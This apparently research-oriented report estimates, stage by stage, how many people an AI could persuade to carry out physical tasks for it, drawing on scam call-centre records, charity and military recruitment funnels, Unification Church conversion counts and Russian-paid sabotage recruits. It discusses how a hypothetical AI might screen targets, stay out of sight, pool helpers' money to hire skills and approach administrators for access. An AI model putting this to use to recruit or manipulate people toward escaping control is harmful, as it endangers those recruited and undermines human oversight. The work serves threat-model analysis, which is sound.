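Staffing gives more indirect evidence of how many people keep complying. Gressel and colleagues, who ran the trial of an AI scammer described earlier, also interviewed 145 insiders and mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. About 260 of them (87%) worked on first contact and building trust. The other 40 or so were senior staff, who persuaded victims to invest but also set strategy, laundered money and ran the technology.

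The 87% is a share of workers, not victims, so it doesn't measure how many people continue from one stage to the next. A stage may need many workers because it loses many people, or because each conversation takes weeks. Most of the payroll went on finding people who would come to trust the operation, and only a small group of workers dealt with them after that. Gressel and colleagues consider the conversational work well suited to language models, which would remove much of that cost. With cheaper conversations, an operation could lose a far larger share of people along the way and still end up with the same number of victims.

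### Payment for a promised gain

Someone who pays a fraudster five times has complied with five requests for money, but thinks of the payments as investments. Gustafson sent $2,500 because Adams had promised to return it with a profit within three days. Later in the fraud, customers often paid to recover money they had already sent, because agents told them they owed a tax or commission and couldn't withdraw anything until they paid it. A volunteer with no money to recover doesn't have this reason to continue.

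For this reason, repeated payment is weak evidence that people would keep complying with demanding requests that promise them nothing. It shows how long people will keep paying when someone has deceived them into believing that it serves their own interest.

Romance scams come somewhat closer, because a person who sends money to a supposed partner in trouble may not expect to profit. Fortune describes a victim named Jean, whose faith in other people's goodness made her susceptible. But these victims still expect affection or a shared future in return.

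Some victims of the call centres also did things that were more like help than payment. They gave agents remote access to their computers and told their banks stories the agents had prepared. According to the investigation's main story, some also unknowingly forwarded money to other victims, as small payouts meant to keep those victims interested. This is the closest example in the records to a useful action as the funnel defines it, and the agents did not have to persuade anyone about its real purpose. Nobody has published a count of the people who did it.

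How much the promised gain matters depends on what an AI would offer. The systems in Karnofsky's scenario have real benefits to give, and those in Yudkowsky and Soares's book can pay people. Their helpers would expect a gain, as the fraud victims did, but might actually receive it. In these cases the fraud records are a fair guide to how many people would keep complying. They may even understate the number, because carrying a parcel for wages is a far easier request than handing over one's savings. The records are least useful for an AI that asks people to make real sacrifices for its sake.

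### A working value for sustained compliance

When people expect to gain, p₂ is probably between 10% and 60%. The top of that range is close to the share of mail-fraud victims who paid a second time, and the bottom is close to both the share who paid more than 20 times and the figure in the last row of the call-centre table. For sacrifices with no promised gain, the range should extend lower, perhaps to 2%, but this is a guess.

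A working value of 10% seems reasonable for the mixture of requests an AI might make. This is less than half of the 25% that applies if repeat payers in the call centres made four further deposits each. If 5% of people take the first costly step, as assumed earlier, a million first replies would lead to 50,000 people taking that step and 5,000 continuing to comply. The extremes are 60 and 240,000 people.

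The upper extreme is almost certainly too high, because the two rates are not independent. A very easy first step attracts people with little commitment, many of whom leave when the requests grow. If the call centres had asked for $2,500 at the start, far fewer than 7% of registrants would have paid, but a larger share of those who did would probably have paid again.

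## Where do charities, armies and religious movements lose people between interest and commitment?

Most people in the fraud records misunderstood what they were paying for, whereas people who sign a petition or apply to join an army know roughly what comes next. Their dropout rates help separate the effect of deception from the ordinary difficulty of getting people to act. They also bear on our least certain number so far, the share of people who keep making sacrifices that promise them no gain, which we guessed was at least 2%.

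### A million members and 2,600 donors

Save Darfur campaigned against mass killing in Darfur, a region of western Sudan. From May 2007 it had a page on Causes, a Facebook application that let people join a campaign, invite friends and donate. In *The Structure of Online Activism*, Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich (2014) analysed complete records of who joined, who recruited whom and who gave how much, up to January 2010. By then the page had 1,174,612 members, who had given a total of $90,776.

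To avoid counting people who had barely had time to act, the researchers calculated the main rates from members who had joined at least 300 days before the records end. Among these people:

- 1,085,463 joined
- about 302,000 recruited at least one other member
- about 2,600 gave money
- about 140 gave more than once

Joining is a first reply and giving is a first costly step, so p₁, the share of members who gave, was 0.24%. Inviting a friend takes so little effort that it hardly counts as a costly step, yet 72% of members never brought in anyone. Some of them may have sent invitations that their friends ignored.

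Members may have given so little partly because each could see that a million others might give instead, as Lewis and colleagues suggest, but a simpler explanation is that joining showed little commitment. Other members had recruited 81% of them, and many of those recruits probably joined just to please a friend. People who joined without an invitation had about 3.6 times the odds of giving, although they could see the same membership count. Even so, only about 0.6% of them gave, so friends' invitations explain a small part of the loss.

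The cause could attract donations by post, which brought Save Darfur more than $1 million in the 2008 fiscal year alone. Lewis and colleagues report that typically 2% to 8% of people who receive a charity mailing donate. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of post, because charities often write to people who have given before.

### Signing a petition and giving money

Membership of a Facebook group is an unusually weak signal, so it is worth checking the result against people who did slightly more. M+R, an agency that runs campaigns for nonprofits, collected 2025 results from 180 organisations for its 2026 Benchmarks Study. Some of their emails asked for an action such as signing a petition, and others asked for money. With a list of 100,000 subscribers, the median rates imply:

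| Type of email | Click on the link | Do what it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 2,300 | 1,400 |
| Fundraising | 590 | 50 |

M+R calculates each median separately, so no single organisation need have these exact results, but requests for money clearly lose more people than advocacy requests at both steps. Only a quarter as many people click, and about 8% of those who click complete a gift, compared with roughly 60% who complete an advocacy form.

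Many organisations ask for a donation as soon as someone has signed a petition. Only 0.34% of signers give at that point, which turns the 1,400 signatures into about five gifts. Someone who has clicked on an appeal for money is about 25 times as likely to give as someone who has just signed a petition, even though the petition took more effort. The person who clicked was already considering a gift. How many people go on to act seems to depend less on how much effort the first reply took than on whether it answered the same kind of request.

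These rates are for a single message, but the median subscriber received 31 fundraising emails during the year. At 0.05% each, those emails would produce about 1.6 gifts per 100 subscribers, far more than the response rate for one email suggests. It was also a good year for fundraisers, with online revenue up 15% as supporters reacted to cuts in government funding.

M+R's retention figures are more useful for p₂. Of people who gave online for the first time in 2024, 24% gave again in 2025. Among 2024 donors who had also given in an earlier year, 66% did. As with the repeat payers in the mail frauds, the higher rate may come from habit or merely from sorting, since the second group excludes people who were never going to give twice.

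People who set up a monthly donation keep giving much longer than one-time donors. About 90% are still giving after two months, 71% after a year and slightly more than half after two years. Their donations continue unless they cancel, while a one-time donor has to decide to give again. Similarly, someone who agreed to house a stranger's computer equipment could leave it in the garage without making a new decision, but would have to make one to buy more cables.

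### From an enquiry to a uniform

Armies ask for far more than $29, and they reject many of the people who come forward. Their losses therefore include both people who are unwilling and people who are not capable, two groups that are separate in the funnel.

IPA's *US Army*, a case summary from a British advertising trade body, reports that the Army used to collect half a million leads a year, of whom 3% signed up. That is about 15,000 people, at a cost of $32,000 each. RAPP's *The U.S. Army faced a battle with recruitment*, written by a marketing agency that worked on the problem, adds that around 60% of leads were ineligible or lost interest, but does not separate the two groups. Both accounts promote the campaign that followed, so they may overstate how poor the earlier results were.

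Later stages lose a much smaller share. USMEPCOM's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), from the command that tests and examines applicants for the American forces, gives these totals for the 2025 fiscal year:

- 497,699 reviews of an applicant's medical history
- 376,984 medical examinations
- 226,117 enlistment contracts

There were 45 contracts for every 100 medical reviews, compared with 3 for every 100 leads in the advertising figures. By the time of a medical review, applicants have usually talked to a recruiter, and many unsuitable or half-hearted people have already gone. The totals don't follow one group of people through the year. The Space Force signed 729 contracts but had only 671 medical examinations, which would be impossible if everyone went through each stage once in the same year.

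The Department of Defense's *2020 Qualified Military Available (QMA) Study* (2023) estimates that 23% of young Americans are eligible for military service without a waiver, which is permission to join despite a disqualifying condition. The previous estimate was 29%. Excess weight is the most common single reason for ineligibility, though 44% of those who are ineligible have several reasons. The share of young people inclined to serve is even smaller, and fell from 16% in 2003 to 10% in 2022, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025).

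If eligibility and inclination were unrelated, about 2.3% of young people would be both eligible and inclined to enlist. The two may well be related, because someone who hopes to enlist has a reason to stay fit and avoid drugs. Either way, the 23% eligibility figure describes all young people, so it can't be used as a stage rate for applicants, some of whom will receive waivers.

Losses continue after recruits sign a contract. The Army loses nearly a quarter of its soldiers within two years of enlistment, according to *The Army Is Losing Nearly One-Quarter of Soldiers* (2025). The Army counts recruits only once they leave for training or a preparatory course, so this figure excludes anyone who signs but backs out before then.

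### Why British applicants disappear

British records separate refusal by the Army from withdrawal by the applicant, at least roughly. The Ministry of Defence's *Army* (2024), an answer to a parliamentary question, lists applications and rejections for the regular Army. UK Defence Journal's *British Army recruit numbers drop 38% since 2019* supplies the number who began training and the share who failed to reach its second phase, which teaches a specific trade. For the 2022/23 recruiting year, the stages were:

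| Stage | Number | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 58,870 | 100% |
| Applications that the Army did not reject | 35,770 | 61% |
| Recruits who began training | 5,560 | 9% |
| Recruits who reached the second phase | about 3,800 | 6% |

Medical problems were the main reason for 14,656 of the 23,100 rejections. But the largest loss comes afterwards, among the about 30,000 applications, half of the total, that were not rejected but did not lead to a place in training that year. Some were still in progress, and one person can apply more than once, but most of these applicants probably withdrew or stopped responding.

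Figures that the Labour Party released while in opposition support this reading. In one year, 74,000 of 137,000 applicants to the three British armed services gave up, according to Forces News' *Damning figures for UK military recruitment*. Labour blamed delays, but only 8,400 of the 54,128 people who withdrew from the Army's process had waited six months or more. Shorter waits may have discouraged others, but many probably changed their minds, found another job or had never been very serious. The Ministry of Defence's *Quarterly service personnel statistics* (2026) mention applications from people who only need to prove that they are looking for work.

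An army also has a limited number of places, so a low rate of entry is weak evidence of how many people would have served if asked. In the year to March 2026 the regular Army received 115,020 applications, and Forces News' *One-in, one-out as Ministry of Defence confirms British Army is not undermanned* reports that 7,252 people began basic training. That is about 6%, well below the 9% of 2022/23, although more people began training than in that year. The Army was already slightly above its recommended minimum size. For one week in August 2024 it had opened certain trades to applicants from Commonwealth countries, and Commonwealth citizens made up 41% of that financial year's applications for non-officer posts as a result. Because the Army caps their entry, most of those applications could never have led to a job.

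An AI that needed ten helpers would face the same limit. If a thousand suitable people came forward, 990 would be surplus, and its conversion rate would look very low, at 1%.

### A weekend with the Unification Church

Unlike soldiers, members of the Unification Church in the 1970s had no salary and no legal duty to stay. The church, whose founder Sun Myung Moon claimed to be the Messiah, expected full-time members to live communally, spend long hours selling flowers or handing out tracts, and accept a marriage partner they might never have met. Outsiders called members "Moonies", and many believed the church brainwashed them.

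Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested that belief by counting. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, describes how she followed more than 1,000 people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book, gives the final share as 4%. Per 1,000 people who attended, the stages were:

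- about 100 joined for more than a week
- about 40 were full-time members two years later

Attending the workshop already meant giving up a weekend. Most of those who dropped out did so straight afterwards, when they were asked for a whole way of life instead of two days. They faced this choice after a weekend of constant attention. The Spectator's reviewer describes hosts who never left a guest alone and were lavish with compliments.

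Barker concluded that people could resist the church's methods and that the effects could be reversed. Her evidence is strong because she followed everyone who attended, including those who left at once. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, points out that supporters of the brainwashing theory relied mainly on former members, especially those whose families had paid to have them removed by force. Their accounts cannot show how many people resisted. Marc Galanter's American study of 104 potential converts found much the same as Barker's.

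The count can also support the opposite worry. Four in a hundred people gave up their ordinary lives for at least two years after a weekend workshop with strangers, whereas only about one in 400 of Save Darfur's members on Facebook gave it any money. But the people at the workshop had already agreed to spend a weekend with a religious movement, and many may have been looking for something like it. Nobody can tell how much the personal attention added without a similar workshop that left it out.

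The loss before the workshop is harder to establish. Wikipedia's article on Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie* states that fewer than 1 in 200 visitors to a centre remained in the movement two years later. If 4% of workshop guests remained, at most about one visitor in eight went on to a workshop. This is a rough calculation from a secondary source, which also gives somewhat different workshop figures (fewer than 25% joining and 5% remaining after one year).

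### Do bigger requests lose more people?

Within a single audience they do. Members of the Save Darfur page were more than 100 times as likely to recruit somebody as to give money, and nonprofit subscribers were 28 times as likely to complete an advocacy form as to donate. But the pattern reverses when the cases stand side by side. This table scales each of them to a million first replies:

| First reply | First costly step | Still committed later |
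|---|---|---|
| Joined the Save Darfur page | 2,400 gave money | about 130 gave again |
| Signed a petition | 3,400 gave money | about 800 gave the next year |
| Visited a Unification Church centre | at most 125,000 attended a workshop | fewer than 5,000 were members two years later |
| Enquired about the US Army | 30,000 enlisted | about 23,000 served at least two years |
| Applied to the British Army | 94,000 began training | about 65,000 reached the second phase |

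The figure of 800 is based on the assumption that petition signers who donate return as often as other new donors, and the American figure on the assumption that everyone who signs a contract goes on to training. The order of the rows would stay the same if either assumption were wrong.

Enlisting demands far more of a person than donating $29, yet a much larger share of those who showed interest in enlisting went through with it. Much of the difference comes from what people expected when they first replied. An army applicant has a job in mind and expects a demanding process, while someone who joins a Facebook page expects nothing further. Losses seem to depend on both how much the next request demands and how far it goes beyond what the person had in mind when replying.

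In 2024-25, 4% of applicants to the British Army's reserve became entrants, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Reserve Forces*. That rate is no better than the regular Army's, even though reservists serve only part-time. The ministry points to older applicants and to the difficulty of combining service with a job and a family. A smaller commitment can be harder to keep if a person has to fit it around other obligations, as people do with most favours for a stranger.

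### Do a few people do most of the work?

A small minority brought in most members of the online Save Darfur page, either directly or through people they had recruited. One person recruited 1,196 members. When Lewis and colleagues removed the most influential 1% from the records, along with everyone who had joined directly or indirectly through them, the page lost 63% of its members and 47% of the money.

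Those percentages overstate what the top 1% contributed. Some of the people they brought in would have joined through another friend, and anyone who happened to join early had more time to build a long chain of recruits. Donations to Save Darfur were also less concentrated than revenue in the mail frauds, where fewer than one victim in ten supplied most of the money. The largest donor gave $2,500, under 3% of the total, and 95% of donors gave only once.

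Unlike a supporter of a charity or religious movement, an army recruit cannot decide to do a thousandth of the work. Where people choose their own level of effort, the average contribution per supporter is a poor guide to what an operation can achieve, because one tireless recruiter may be worth more than 10,000 ordinary members. Whether any one campaign attracts such a person is largely a matter of luck.

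### Pay and personal contact

The two armies have the highest rates in the table and are the only organisations in it that pay. Pay is probably a large part of the reason, but armies also offer training and status, and their legal contracts make leaving difficult. Three-quarters of American soldiers stay for two years, but this is weak evidence of how many volunteers will stay, because volunteers can stop answering.

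Trials of health apps offer a cleaner test of whether personal contact keeps people involved, since the participants want the benefit for themselves and the app asks for little except time. *Dropout Rates in Clinical Trials of Smartphone Apps for Depressive Symptoms* (Torous, Lipschitz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 trials with 3,336 participants. About 26% dropped out, or 48% after a correction for trials that probably went unpublished. Dropout was lower when a person gave feedback alongside the app, but the trials differed in other ways too, so the feedback may not have caused the difference.

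Save Darfur's records are consistent with this. A member whose recruiter had donated had about seven times the odds of donating. Members who recruited many people got slightly less from each, and invitations sent longer after the recruiter joined worked slightly better. Lewis and colleagues take this to mean that selective invitations work better than mass ones. But friends also resemble each other, so a donor's friends may have cared more about Darfur or had more money.

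Personal contact thus seems to help, but hosts at Barker's workshops who devoted an entire weekend to their guests still lost nine out of ten. Barnes argues that an AI companion could spend hours with each person. That is a reason to expect more people to comply than would after an email, but it doesn't imply that most would.

### How the scam estimates compare

The low end of our range for p₁ now looks quite solid. Among visitors to the spammers' pharmacy site, 0.27% tried to buy something. The share who gave money was 0.24% on the Save Darfur page and 0.34% among petition signers. The agreement is partly luck, because the pharmacy and petition figures describe a single visit, while the Save Darfur figure covers at least 300 days. Still, all three cases combine a nearly effortless reply with an open request for money, and in each case fewer than one person in 200 went on to pay.

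These figures are also consistent with the working value of 5% for people whose first reply was already about the thing on offer. That value lies between the 3% of American army leads who enlisted and the 8% of people who gave after clicking on a charity's appeal, and the call centres' 7% deposit rate is close to it. None of these cases supports the upper limit of 40%, which still rests on the scam conversations alone. Applicants at the medical stage of American recruiting came closest, but they had made their first reply long before.

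The lawful cases provide estimates of p₂ for people who expected no material gain, which the fraud records lacked. The share who continued was 4% for workshop guests after two years, 5% for Save Darfur donors and 24% for new donors to nonprofits. Our guessed lower limit of 2% was therefore a little pessimistic, though no case involved requests as odd as those an AI might make. In the scams, call-centre customers who paid again usually sent far more than the first time, whereas most Save Darfur donors never gave again. Such steep increases may depend on a promised return.

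We therefore keep 5% and 10% for approaches that offer people a gain, and use 0.3% and 5% to 25% for open appeals to sympathy after an effortless reply. Out of a million people who first reply, 5,000 would still be complying after an offer of gain, and 150 to 750 after an appeal to sympathy. American army recruiting does better than either, with about 23,000 people who have already passed a medical examination and an aptitude test. It does this with a salary, a national network of recruiters and a name that everybody recognises. An anonymous AI would have none of these at the start.

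## How many compliers have the money, skills, access or location a task needs?

With the working values chosen so far, a million first replies lead to about 5,000 people who keep complying because they expect to gain something. How many of them could do a particular job depends mostly on the job. Well over a thousand could probably put $5,000 into a new company, but there may be nobody who can repair an elevator. The share of continuing compliers who are capable, p₃, therefore needs separate values for money, skills, access and location.

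Official statistics can supply a starting value for each requirement. The statistics used here describe Americans in general, so they give the right p₃ only if the audience is American and capable people are exactly as willing to comply as everyone else.

### How common each capability is

People are more likely to have the money a task needs than the skills, access or location. In the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), 38% of adults said they could immediately cover an emergency expense of $5,000 or more using only savings, which would be enough to pay the early bills of a small company. Another 30% said the most they could cover was less than $500.

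This measure misses people who borrow. Annika Gustafson, the Swedish victim described earlier, paid mostly with borrowed money, and a test based on $5,000 of savings would have ruled her out.

Most people could not raise much larger sums even by selling everything they own. *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2019 to 2022* (Aladangady, Bricker and colleagues, 2023) reports a median net worth of about $3.8 million for the richest tenth of families and $3,500 for the poorest quarter. Its figures imply that more than 60% of families have a net worth below $360,000, and many of their assets are homes and pensions, which take time to turn into cash.

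Skills vary far more in how common they are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 155.5 million American jobs in May 2025. Elevator and escalator repairers held 23,790 of them, or about 1 in 6,500, while electricians held 757,220, or about 1 in 205. The survey leaves out the self-employed and retired people who still know the trade, so the number of people with each skill is somewhat higher. But these are shares of jobs, and many adults have no job, which lowers the share of adults with each skill.

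Nobody publishes an official count of employees with privileged access to their employer's computer systems. Network and systems administrators are a reasonable stand-in. They hold 314,340 jobs, or about 1 in 500. Including database staff and network architects would double the number.

The national share of people who are administrators is a poor guide to how many have the right access, because each administrator has access at only one organisation. Someone who runs a hospital's network in Ohio can restore that hospital's deleted files but not those of a bank in Texas. If a task needs administrator access at a company with four administrators, only four people in the world have it, however many people reply.

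The Bureau's map gives a rough idea of how many compliers would be in the right location. It divides the country into about 530 metropolitan and other areas, so the average area has roughly 293,000 jobs, or 0.2% of the total. A task in a large city would be easier to staff because large cities have many more jobs. The share is much smaller for a worldwide audience. If all 293,000 workers in an average area used ChatGPT every week, they would be only about 1 in 4,100 of its users.

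The last column of this table shows how many of the 5,000 compliers would be capable if willingness and capability were unrelated.

| Capability | Example of a task | Measure | Share | Among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Fund a small company | Adults who could cover $5,000 from savings | 38% | 1,900 |
| Skills | Repair an elevator | Jobs held by elevator repairers | 0.015% | 0.8 |
| Access | Restore a company's deleted files | Jobs held by systems administrators | 0.2% | 10, at any company |
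| Location | Collect the keys to an office | Jobs in an average area | 0.2% | 9 |

Many tasks need more than one of money, skills, access and location. Signing a lease on a small office, for example, takes someone who can pay the deposit and is close enough to view the rooms. If savings and location are unrelated, about 1 adult in 1,400 has the money and is nearby, which would be three or four of the 5,000.

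Even if every elevator repairer had $5,000, only about 1 person in 3.5 million would have the money, the training and a home in one particular area. The share falls to about 1 in 9 million if repairers are no more likely than anyone else to have the money. This second figure is too low, because skilled people tend to have savings. Elevator repairers earn $109,820 a year on average, and 75% of adults with family incomes of at least $100,000 have set aside three months' expenses, compared with 55% of all adults.

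### How scammers screen for money

Fraudsters check at the start whether a person has money, rather than after weeks of compliance. In the call centres of the Scam Empire leak, agents asked about age, job, salary and nationality on the first calls. According to Qurium, one agent quickly dropped a 21-year-old woman, presumably because she was unlikely to have savings. There was no upper age limit, and some targets were over 80. Another agent noted that a 63-year-old Canadian owned a company and earned more than 150,000 Canadian dollars a year.

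The question about nationality was meant to screen out people from the United States, Israel and Germany, whom the call centres generally refused as customers, probably because they feared lawsuits. This excluded some people who were able and willing to pay, and an AI that wanted to avoid attention might have to exclude similar groups.

Some of the screening happened before any phone call. The call centres paid marketers more for customers from some countries because, according to Qurium, they expected those customers to have more money.

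Workers in the romance-scam compounds followed a similar procedure. One trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn a target's age, job, city, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and that the team then decided whether to continue. They dropped people who had little money, rarely replied, kept expressing doubts or never warmed to them. This made sense because the next stage took weeks of a worker's time. Scammers using an AI that can hold conversations cheaply would have less reason to drop anyone early.

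The compounds screened for willingness as well as money, preferring people who were lonely and not very sceptical. This suits a business that only needs its targets to pay, but it would suit a technical task less well, because someone who seldom questions what they are told may also fail to notice that a machine is wired wrongly.

Such early screening creates a risk of counting the same loss twice. The call centres' 7% deposit rate is a share of everyone who registered, including people like the 21-year-old whom agents rejected as too poor. Anyone who has paid five times has also shown that they could find the money, so p₃ among repeat payers is probably well above 38% for a task that needs only a modest sum. Double counting isn't a problem for skills, access or location, because the scammers asked about jobs and cities only to judge a person's finances or build rapport.

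### Are willing people less capable than average?

The main evidence comes from a 2019 survey of people who had reported a scam. DeLiema and colleagues found that respondents who lost money were lonelier than those who didn't, and more often had nobody to discuss the offer with. They answered an average of 2.7 out of 5 financial questions correctly, compared with 3.3 for people who had refused to engage. Of those who lost money, 38% said they probably or certainly could not raise $2,000 within a month, compared with 20% of the others.

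Since 23% of all respondents lost money, those last two percentages imply that:

- about 19% of the people who could raise $2,000 had lost money
- about 36% of the people who could not raise it had lost money

People with access to $2,000 were about half as likely to have complied as people without it. The true difference may be smaller, because the survey came after the scam and some victims may have lacked $2,000 only because of what they had lost.

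The Federal Reserve data are consistent with this and do not depend on who files a complaint. In 2025, 10% of adults with family incomes below $50,000 experienced fraud that didn't involve a credit card, compared with 7% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Much of this fraud involved debit cards, though, and a thief can copy a card number without persuading its owner of anything. The largest tenth of losses started at $11,500 in the higher-income group, compared with $4,750 in the lower-income group.

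In the opposite case, the type of offer determines who responds. In *Does One Size Fit All?*, DeLiema, Li and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,375 people who had reported scams into groups based on what the scammer had said to them. In "opportunity" scams, which promise something good such as an investment return, a prize, a job or a romance, people lost money more often if they had higher incomes, were men or had been to college.

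People who could not raise $2,000 also lost money more often in these scams. This result and the one for income can both be true, because someone with a good salary and large debts belongs to both groups. But in scams that relied on threats, such as a fake tax demand, people who could not raise $2,000 were less likely to respond. Only 307 people in the sample had lost money, so the estimates for each type of scam are fairly uncertain.

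Victims of investment fraud made up less than 2% of the 2019 sample, which could explain why the average victim in it looked poor and uninformed. DeLiema and colleagues cite two earlier studies that looked only at investment fraud and found that people with higher financial literacy were more likely to be victims. In the call-centre files, the average customer was a man over 50. Among Americans aged 60 or over, 71% can cover three months' expenses from a reserve fund, compared with 37% of those under 30.

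However, the call centres' victims are weak evidence that well-off people are more willing. Call centres that hang up on 21-year-olds will end up with older and richer victims even if younger and poorer people are just as easy to persuade. The survey by scam type is better evidence because it covers many unrelated scammers, although some of them presumably screened their targets too.

The studies suggest that whether compliers are more or less likely than other people to have what a task needs depends on the request. An offer to invest interests people who have money, while an offer of easy work is likely to interest people who need money. Military applicants who reach a medical review are probably eligible more often than young Americans in general.

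None of these studies measured whether people with rare skills or privileged access are easier or harder to persuade. The closest evidence concerns warnings. In the 2019 survey, 9% of people who had already heard of the scam lost money, compared with 34% of those who had not. In the later analysis, DeLiema and colleagues found that prior knowledge reduced vulnerability by up to 86%. People who follow news about scams probably differ in other ways, so warnings may explain only part of the reduction.

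Employers have good reason to warn systems administrators about suspicious requests. Administrators also have more to lose than most people, since their average salary is $103,680. If warnings work as well for them as for consumers, they might comply at between a seventh and a quarter of the usual rate. This estimate extrapolates from ordinary scams, and a request that looked like routine work might not raise suspicion.

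### How much the correlation changes the count

Suppose a million people receive a request, 10,000 of them (1%) can carry it out, and 10,000 (1%) comply. If ability and compliance are independent, 1% of the capable people comply, which leaves 100 capable compliers. The table shows how this number changes if more or less than 1% of capable people comply, while the total number of compliers stays at 10,000.

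| Capable people who comply | Capable compliers | Compliance among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.01% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.00% |
| 3% | 300 | 0.98% |

The number of useful people varies by a factor of 30, but compliance among everyone else hardly changes. A study that reported only the overall rate would find 1% in every case. Nearly all the evidence in the previous sections comes from such studies.

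The top row's figure of 10 capable compliers is a little lower than the evidence supports. If capable people comply half as often as others, as answers to the $2,000 question suggest, there are about 50. If they respond like people who had heard of a scam beforehand, there are 14 to 26.

The bottom row is harder to assess. The analysis by scam type shows that people with higher incomes are sometimes more likely to lose money, but its published summary does not give the size of the difference. A factor of three is only an illustration, though it is plausible for an offer that suits the people it needs.

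The correlation between capability and compliance matters much less when most people are capable. About 76% of the 2019 respondents could raise $2,000, as could 62% of those who lost money. People who could raise it were half as likely to comply, but the number of compliers who could raise it was only 18% lower than it would be if capability and compliance were independent. A strong correlation greatly reduces the number of capable compliers only when the capability is already rare, such as having an elevator licence or an administrator's password.

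### Can one person's money buy another person's skill?

So far, each person has needed to be both willing and capable, but a complier with money could pay someone who has never heard of the cause to do the work. At the median wages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics data, $5,000 covers about 95 hours of an elevator repairer's wages or 165 hours of an electrician's. A customer would get fewer hours because the price also includes the employer's overheads and profit.

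Finding someone nearby would usually be possible, since an average area has about 45 elevator repairers and 1,400 electricians. A repairer would need no persuading to do what looks like a normal job, although hired strangers may not finish such jobs properly.

Fraud networks already use their victims' money to buy skills. The larger network in the Scam Empire leak paid outside marketers at least $11 million in one year, according to Qurium. A single small payment can cover some technical work. A trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a ready-made copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200.

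Where hiring is possible, compliers therefore need money rather than skill, and the number of capable people among the 5,000 rises from fewer than one to as many as 1,900. They can also pool their money. If each of the 1,900 gave $5,000, the total would be $9.5 million, enough to pay about 86 elevator repairers for a year. This total is optimistic, because many people who can cover a $5,000 emergency would not hand over that sum. But the average payer in the same leak sent more than $5,000, and a few sent far more, so a small number of large contributors could make up for many who gave nothing.

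A campaign with money can hire trained workers much faster than it can train new ones. Nearly all elevator repairers learn through an apprenticeship, and most states require a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to the occupation. A willing complier with no training could not become a repairer in a few weeks, however much the campaign paid. The Bureau projects about 2,000 openings a year, many of them to replace people who leave, so a plan that needed hundreds of additional repairers would soon have to hire them away from other employers.

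Access is the hardest of the four to buy. An electrician can take a stranger's money without doing anything wrong, but an administrator who opened an employer's files for payment would be breaking a duty and perhaps the law. Some administrators would refuse, and any of them could report the offer. Approaching people who already have access would avoid waiting for one to turn up among the compliers, but they would still have to agree.

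Location falls somewhere in between. A complier can travel to an office to collect a set of keys or pay a local courier to do it. Signing the lease is harder to delegate, because the landlord may want to meet the tenant and check their finances, and whoever signs becomes responsible for the rent.

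## What have people recruited or hired online for physical tasks achieved?

p₄ measures the next stage, where a person with the right money, skills, access and location still has to do the job. Fraud records are of little use here because a victim who pays has already done what the fraudster wanted. Two other sources are more relevant. Russian intelligence services pay people in Europe and Ukraine to start fires, plant bombs and photograph buildings, and since February 2026 a website called RentAHuman has let AI agents hire people for errands.

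The sabotage is good evidence of what such recruits do once they have agreed. But human handlers ran it, so it can't show whether an AI would have found or managed the same recruits.

### Sabotage in Europe

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation, and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a list of incidents they attribute to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026. The incidents range from graffiti to explosives. About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Many were first contacted by a stranger online, but others were recruited through friends, prison contacts or people they had known before the war.

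The update doesn't separate completed attacks from foiled ones, but an earlier version of the list did, according to the German broadcaster DW. Of the 110 known plots it covered up to July 2025, 89 (81%) went ahead and the authorities foiled 21.

That share is probably too high, because intelligence services often keep quiet about plots they have stopped, and a recruit who takes an advance payment and does nothing may never be noticed. However, the list also leaves out fires that investigators never connect to Russia, which makes the share too low. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while the list has 15 incidents in Germany for all four years. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its update, 29 were older cases it had previously missed.

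Some attacks go ahead but achieve little. In September 2024 two pairs of men tried to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplies Ukraine's military, and the second pair, who had travelled from Spain, failed to set it alight. In November 2025 three Ukrainians blew up railway track in eastern Poland to derail trains. One train narrowly missed the damaged section. The most serious successes include a fire that destroyed a London warehouse holding military equipment for Ukraine.

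Some tasks are so simple that they can hardly fail. Fornusek (2026) reports in *Poland detains Ukrainians suspected of vandalizing monuments on Russia's behalf* that Polish authorities have accused five Ukrainians of defacing monuments to stoke tension between Poland and Ukraine. Whoever ordered and paid for the inscriptions had already received them by the time of the arrests.

### What the recruits could do

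ICCT found no typical recruit. The largest group came from former Soviet states, most often Ukraine, and were in their thirties to fifties. Many of them were unemployed, in debt or in manual work. Among all 172 perpetrators, in categories that overlap:

- 44 had a criminal record
- 26 clearly supported the Kremlin
- 25 were 21 or younger, including 11 under 18
- 12 belonged to violent football-fan groups
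- 10 had links to the far right

Few of these people had relevant qualifications, and most tasks, such as photographing a railway line or spray-painting a wall, didn't require any. The more sophisticated attacks tended to come from people who already had relevant experience or strong convictions. One of the railway bombers reportedly had a long-standing relationship with Russian intelligence and had taken part in a failed bombing of a Ukrainian factory. A man who planned attacks on NATO bases in Germany had fought in a pro-Russian militia a decade earlier and was still in touch with his former commander.

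About 90% of the perpetrators worked with at least one other person, so 172 people is a surprisingly low number for 151 incidents. This is partly because some groups acted repeatedly. For example, Serbian police arrested 11 people in September 2025 over a series of incidents in Paris and Berlin. Many participants must also remain unidentified, and they may well be more competent than the ones investigators know about.

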